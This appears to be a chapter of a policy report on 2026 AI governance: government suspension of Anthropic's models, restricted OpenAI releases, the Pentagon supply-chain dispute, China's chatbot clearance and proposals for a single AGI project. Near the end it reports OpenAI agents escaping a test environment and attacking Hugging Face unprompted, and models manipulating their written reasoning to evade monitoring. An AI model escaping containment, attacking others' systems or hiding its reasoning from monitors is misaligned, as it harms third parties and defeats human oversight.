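The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models could do the same things without any bypass, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's technical account to judge.

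The dispute arose even though, according to Anthropic, the US government was among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

### How an export control stops a domestic product

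American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The restriction on Fable 5 therefore applied to an Indian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Delhi, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to separate Americans from foreigners within 90 minutes, so a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too. A maker of machine tools can usually identify its few hundred customers, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users may know only an email address and a payment card for each, neither of which shows nationality. Many people also reach a model through other companies' software that uses its API. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that even this indirect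 use could count as an export.

The Commerce Department could act this quickly because it used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export and requires no prior public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell semiconductors to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter relied on one provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another that lets the department require a licence for specific exports (Mayer Brown, 2026).

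Lawyers doubted that either provision authorized the order. Customers use a closed model over the internet without receiving a copy, and export specialists told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could have treated the model's answers as the export, but objects that the letter named the models themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. Anthropic complied, and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks, leaving the legal question unresolved.

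The decision was also unusually concentrated in one department. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for over 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

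Anthropic's own list of commitments, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more detailed:

- government evaluators will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff;
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse;
- it will provide staff and computing power for joint research;
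- it will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the filter interrupts harmless programming requests more often.

Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and Anthropic had asked for common rules before the dispute. But it also had strong reasons to settle, because it was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off Anthropic's models at any time. The commitments were therefore not entirely voluntary, even if the company would have made some version of them anyway.

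Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in safeguards. A weakness would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. If officials had already had such a scale, they and Anthropic could at least have used the same measurements in their dispute. By Anthropic's account, the weakness in Fable 5 would have scored low on giving attackers new abilities.

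### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first, as one would expect of an official given the earlier discussion of blame.

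OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access, and that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving them "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI also reported that Sol, its strongest model, had not reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. The government therefore asked for more caution than OpenAI's policy required.

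The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and added that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

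This was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. In that situation, a request can work much like an order, and it is harder to challenge because the company has no order to contest in court.

| Model | What happened in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5** | offline from 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
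| **Mythos 5** | offline from 12 to 26 June for the first US organisations to regain it | 14 |
| **GPT-5.6** | planned for 26 June, public on 9 July | 13 |

Spencer Fane puts the interruption to Anthropic's models at 18 days, counting to the day Commerce withdrew the controls. Other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, waited longer than the table shows. Each of these interruptions was still much shorter than the nine weeks Anthropic chose to wait between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5.

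### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the review framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. By then, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had shown a preview to large companies but left out most open-source developers.

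In October Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the secret framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for the UK's AI Security Institute, which got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. The framework may not have been the reason, but outsiders cannot check.

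The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. There was still no sign of the framework in early December, when officials and company leaders set deadlines under a separate, non-binding accord from September, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn what American officials can measure. These risks do not explain why the public cannot know how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

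### The dispute over a licensing system

Officials presented both interventions as temporary security measures. In June, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Officials lifted the restrictions quickly, which supports his account.

The companies accepted review in principle. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman approved of government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Both companies had a commercial reason to want clear rules, which would help them plan release dates.

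Critics objected that the government had created a licensing system without a law. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In the week after the Anthropic letter, officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House cyber office were all involved. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the head of the cyber office believed that the Treasury had become too involved, although the White House said publicly that the president's team was working closely together.

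The critics disagree on the remedy, and some want the government to have more formal power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model temporarily. The article proposes that Congress grant this power, require disclosure, provide for court review and perhaps give itself the right to overrule the decision. Just Security's essay focuses more on the companies. It argues that leading firms could benefit from an informal system because they have the best access to officials, and that "trusted partner" status could protect them from smaller competitors.

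Some also suspected that politics had influenced the government's treatment of Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center notes that the export controls raised questions about a link to this dispute, and that the administration's allies denied one.

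The treatment of OpenAI counts against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had better relations with the administration, but officials still held back its model when it reached a similar level of ability. They did so with a request, however, while Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic's model was already public and the company had reportedly refused to withdraw it, which could explain the difference without any grudge. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, and suspicions of a political motive are hard to disprove because the process is unpublished.

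Other critics feared that the restrictions would help China. Ball told Axios that cutting off all foreign users without warning had undermined the government's programme to sell American AI abroad. At the G7 summit that week, foreign leaders discussed how to depend less on American companies. This damage to trust could outlast the restrictions. The direct delay was small. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so 19 days is about 9% of the lead, and the controls did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

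### State clearance in China

Chinese developers also wait for officials, because they need state clearance before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Companies build most of the leading models in China, as they do in the United States.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. At first only invited users and business customers could try it. Regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April. The final rules, published in July, took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and several other companies that had just received clearance opened their chatbots around the same time.

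Baidu's public release therefore came 168 days after its presentation, almost nine times as long as Fable 5 was offline. The regulators did not cause all of that delay. Baidu showed only recorded demonstrations in March, which suggests the product was unfinished, and for most of the period there were no final rules to comply with.

China's 2023 rules, the interim measures, remain the basis of its system. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess its security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules do not cover models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. Technical guidance from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets pass marks for sample tests. At least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the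 questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

A Chinese developer can therefore read more of the rules than an American one, though passing the assessment may still take some guesswork. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company failed its first assessment without a clear explanation and needed months to pass.

American officials worried about hacking, whereas the Chinese tests deal largely with political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A chatbot that was dangerously good at breaking into computers might pass the Chinese tests if it avoided forbidden political subjects. The long wait for Ernie Bot is therefore poor evidence that the Chinese state is more careful about catastrophic risks.

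Restrictions on chips are a more likely reason than clearance that Chinese models trail American ones. Clearance delays a public service, but the developer can keep training a better model in the meantime. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that this was a bigger problem for his company than money.

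### Whether review made the models safer

The publicly known improvement to Fable 5 is the new filter, which probably made only a small difference. Anthropic reports that testers from the Commerce Department's centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the department shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and the company had an incentive to make it favourable.

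The controls also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. This may have mattered less than it seems, because checking and patching were already the bottleneck. Partners could still repair known flaws without the model, and nobody could misuse it during the two weeks it was unavailable.

The case that government review led to a real improvement is somewhat stronger for GPT-5.6. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, and outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards throughout the preview. But he did not describe the changes, and OpenAI might have made some of them anyway. The public cannot tell whether the 13 days removed a serious danger or only gave officials time to reassure themselves.

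Review could have a larger effect on how companies behave before the next launch. In the earlier worked example, a company with a close rival released early because testing saved it only 8, while it lost 35 by waiting. Suppose the government may now block an unsafe model, and a blocked company would lose first place, which is worth 60. If testing lowers the chance of a block from 60% to 10%, it saves another 30. The total saving of 38 is more than the 35 lost by waiting, so the company tests.

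A review can also let companies be careful without falling behind, if the government holds back every competitor for the same length of time. Something close to this happened in the early summer of 2026, when the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 until July. But this resulted from two separate improvised decisions, and the government has published nothing that guarantees equal treatment next time.

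Companies have much less incentive to test if they do not know what officials want. If testing lowered the chance of a block only from 60% to 55%, it would save another 3 instead of 30, and the company in the example would again release early. It might gain more from trying to persuade officials than from testing. Anthropic's representatives spent much of June travelling to Washington to argue its case, according to The Next Web. Altman predicted that OpenAI's next review would go more smoothly because the company now understood the process.

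## Government as buyer and builder of AI

Governments buy AI systems and help build them, and in both roles they can have reasons to hurry. In January 2026 the US government told its armed forces to adopt new models faster, although it held back new models that June.

### The Defense Department's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It plans to make suppliers' ability to meet this target a primary criterion in future purchases.

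Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with companies on a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, and he set no penalty for missing that target. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* calls the target a mandate, which is slightly stronger than his wording.

His two main reasons were that frontier models improve so quickly that soldiers should not be using ones that are months or years old, and that he expected military AI to remain a race in which "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, so he may have meant agreement among officials rather than what AI researchers mean by the word.

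Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible obstacles to speed and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also gave the AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys models. The strategy requires no comparable monthly measure of accidents or errors.

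Because the 30 days start at public release, the target mainly leaves less time for checks after release and does not directly require companies to release sooner. METR's review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, for example, appeared five weeks after the model's launch, by which time a military office that met the target would already have been using the model. This hardly matters for drafting letters, but the strategy sets the same 30 days for AI agents that plan campaigns and carry out attacks.

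### What the department and Anthropic demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users to do some things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive hacking, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

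That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all such limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal decisions and believed that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about citizens.

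Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception. His objection was reasonable, because a commander could hardly wait for a company to respond. Anthropic's narrower point that its engineers knew where the model failed was also reasonable.

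On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how Anthropic could be too dangerous to use if the military needed Claude enough to compel its supply.

Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

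### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Early ruling in 2026** | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
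| **Main ruling in 2026** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

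The Washington court read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority considered a supplier's motives irrelevant. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves by training each new version, and the department cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own conditions.

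The court's concern about new versions is more serious if the department replaces its models every few months and has only 30 days to check each one. Longer testing would address that concern. Judge Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why this testing was not enough.

Michael's friendly email and the threat to compel supply make it doubtful that officials really feared sabotage. Even if they did, changing suppliers would have been a simpler remedy. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

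The designation under the 2018 law still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

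### How a customer changes a developer's rules

The government owned no part of Anthropic, and the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. But many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the government, and more than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least twenty times the yearly value of the agreement.

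A threat to a supplier's other business can change a decision that losing the contract alone would not. Suppose a government contract worth 10 to a company requires it to drop a safety rule it values at 20. The company keeps the rule and gives up the contract. If keeping the rule also brings a 30% chance of losing other business worth 100, the expected loss rises from 10 to 40, and the company drops the rule.

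Anthropic kept its two limits despite this kind of threat. It may have valued them very highly or expected to win in court, and its public stand may have attracted some customers and staff. But it had already dropped most of its other restrictions before the ultimatum, when it risked losing only the contract.

The department could also turn to Anthropic's rivals. On 1 May it announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Some of them may believe that legal limits are enough. But even a company with doubts would know that if it refused, the work would probably go to a competitor. Competition can therefore weaken companies' rules on how their AI is used, just as it can shorten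 testing.

The government also needed its supplier. Within weeks of the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Claude Mythos Preview. A buyer has less power over a company whose product rivals cannot yet match. This gives developers, including cautious ones, another commercial reason to stay at the frontier.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories. On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. According to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), the department is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and data in a single platform. AI models trained on the data would propose experiments, automated laboratories would carry some of them out, and the results would be used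 to improve the models.

The order, published in the Federal Register, set short deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* lists most of them, and they match the dates below.

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **60 days** | 23 January 2026 | list at least 20 scientific challenges |
| **90 days** | 22 February | identify available computers and networks |
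| **120 days** | 24 March | choose the first data and models |
| **240 days** | 22 July | review laboratories that robots could run |
| **270 days** | 21 August | try to show the platform working on one challenge |

The last deadline was loosely worded. The department had only to "seek to demonstrate" a first version, and only if Congress provided enough money.

In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Nvidia and Oracle are also building a computer for the department called Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Solstice will have roughly ten times the capacity of Germany's JUPITER, but only about 15% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has.

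The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals for the Genesis Mission in the first year, the most in the department's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). It had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That is about 6% of the proposals. These figures measure how much work has begun, but it is too early to judge the mission by its discoveries.

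Funding constrains the Genesis Mission. In October the Energy Department announced $159 million in second-phase awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), only about one and a half times the reported cost of developing GPT-4. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

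Control of the models is divided. The order puts the energy secretary in charge of the platform and requires the department to write policies on who owns and may license the results. It does not transfer ownership of commercial models, so OpenAI and Google still decide when to release theirs. The government controls access to its own data and machines, some of which are secret and can't easily be replaced. It can also exclude a partner, as it did in March 2026, when the Energy Department's nuclear weapons branch ordered Anthropic to stop work following Trump's ban. Judge Lin later ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully.

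According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the Genesis mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The comparison may be fair in terms of ambition, but Genesis is organised quite differently. The Manhattan Project concentrated work on the atomic bomb under one general, whereas Genesis spreads fairly small sums over hundreds of projects and leaves its partners free to compete. Hegseth's strategy also favours competition, and one of its headings is "Competition > Centralized Planning".

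### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would still do much of the work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories working together under it. He argued that a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies and should not control a technology with such military power. He added that a secure American lead would leave time for safety work in the last and most dangerous stage.

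Other proposals are international. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a shared institution to build the most advanced AI, with member states forbidding anyone else to build it. Most supporters of a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, want a well-funded public institution that would exist alongside the companies. This would do less to end the race than the consortium would.

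The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the argument that one project would reduce dangerous competition. In the model's simplest version, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level that each team chooses. Suppose five American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, and the five merge. The number of teams falls from six to two, so the race becomes safer unless enmity more than triples. Enmity might rise that much, because two governments that each fear military defeat have more to lose than six companies competing for customers. China also has several strong developers, and unless they merged too, the number of teams would fall by less.

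Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It agreed that a merger would remove competition between Western developers, but thought it could either ease or intensify competition with China. A larger American lead would leave more room to slow down, but an openly national effort could alarm China into spending more.

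Forethought was also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer sites to guard and could use government counterintelligence. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments would probably start attacking it earlier. The US government's security record is mixed. In 2017, criminals and foreign states used hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency to attack computers around the world.

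Forethought's greatest concern was concentrated power. If several companies have similar models, each can expose or resist another's misuse, and customers can switch between them. A single project removes those checks just as AI begins to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have always needed. Forethought therefore tentatively judged that a single project would do more harm than good, and suggested working to make either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a merger.

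The dispute over Claude illustrates this concern. Anthropic could refuse to support mass surveillance because it was a separate company, and a court could then examine how officials responded. In a state project, Anthropic's engineers would have been public employees or contractors working on a government-owned model, probably in secret, and their objections might never have reached a judge. However, having competing suppliers is only a limited safeguard, since eight other companies accepted the terms.

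Supporters of public control argue that voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. This is a good argument, but it is weaker for a secret project, because voters and legislators can only judge what they know about. A state could make developers more accountable by inspecting them and setting legal rules, without owning their models.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even attack its data centres. A large, visible site would make this easier. Their prediction is uncertain, but advocates of an American project can't easily dismiss it, because they expect China to behave just as competitively.

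### How far the historical comparisons hold

The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for relying on secrecy. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949, four years after the original. AI weights may be easier to steal, because a copy is the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build factories to make plutonium.

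The Manhattan Project also shows how secrecy can weaken democratic control. Congress paid about $2 billion for the project, but only a few members knew its purpose. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Such secrecy would be harder to defend for AI, which more than a billion people already use, than it was for a weapons program during a world war.

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the work sped up. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. A government can therefore keep rushing development after the rival it feared has dropped out, because by then it has other uses for the weapon and a large organisation to justify.

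The Manhattan Project would be hard to repeat for AI because the economics differ. In 1942, only the government wanted an atomic bomb, and it owned the factories that companies such as DuPont built and ran. AI companies already have the engineers, the chips and paying customers. A state would have to buy them out, seize them or persuade them to cooperate, and the commission's proposal for large contracts suggests that persuasion is the most likely.

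CERN avoids many of these secrecy problems. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, and each member state has one vote on its council. The arrangement has lasted since 1954, through the Cold War and many changes of government, which shows that countries can share an expensive scientific machine for decades.

CERN is a much better model for a shared institute that studies AI safety than for one that competes with companies to build the strongest model. CERN's members had little reason to cheat, because no country could win a war or dominate a market by finding a particle first, and no company was building a rival collider. CERN's rule that results be published would also be dangerous for frontier AI, for the same reason that an open-weight release is. Its annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs would pay for only a small part of one leading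 company's computing.

Intelsat may be a closer match. The United States and ten other countries set up this satellite organisation in 1964, and members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use, which gave the United States a majority at first. Forethought argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that a leading country would more readily join such a body than one that gave every member an equal vote. But smaller members would have had little power to slow the United States down.

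## Companies call for a slower pace in late 2026

Most plans for a single state or international project assume that competing companies will not slow down by themselves. In the second half of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that AI was advancing too fast to keep safe, and each company held back some of its own work. They asked governments and rivals for much stronger measures than they took alone.

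### OpenAI's pause and warning

During the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computers without being asked to. No one was hurt and the damage was small. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the slowdown mainly affected later models.

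On 6 September OpenAI published two posts about the pace of its research (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to the first, its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, and the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This would bring it closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get there safely.

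The second post, "An Alien Mind", was by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become compulsory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

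Monitoring was one of his main worries. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but newer models can manipulate this text or finish complex tasks without writing any. A company that cannot check its agents has a selfish reason to slow down, because it runs those agents on its own computers.

Kahn points out a tension in Pachocki's post, which also says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. That argument can be made indefinitely, since each more dangerous model creates a need for a better defence. It would be more convincing with evidence that existing models are too weak for the defensive work.

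In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Pachocki as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but warning that it cannot solve the problem alone. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. As with Anthropic's delay of Mythos Preview, the shortage probably made a pause cheaper, because OpenAI could use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

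### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published his own appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He thought earlier calls for a pause, such as an open letter in 2023, had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. By 2026 he believed researchers could use extra time well, but were running out of time because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He feared that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

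His plan would let companies go on training models, but more slowly. It has three steps:

- each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

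Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, whereas METR and Apollo Research have usually had a few days or weeks with a nearly finished model. But embedded evaluators still depend on the company for access, and Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement if it went badly.

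Embedded evaluators would also make a joint slowdown easier to enforce. In the earlier worked example, a company gains 27 by releasing early while its rival tests. If cheating is caught only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 270 to outweigh that gain. If evaluators inside the company raise the detection rate to 90%, a penalty of just over 30 is enough.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If only the United States slowed down for a year, it would lose its lead over China, which averages seven months. The plan therefore depends heavily on its third and hardest step, negotiating with China. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which offer a way to protect the lead if the talks fail but make the talks harder.

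*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days. Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In October he took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one of them.

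### The White House accord

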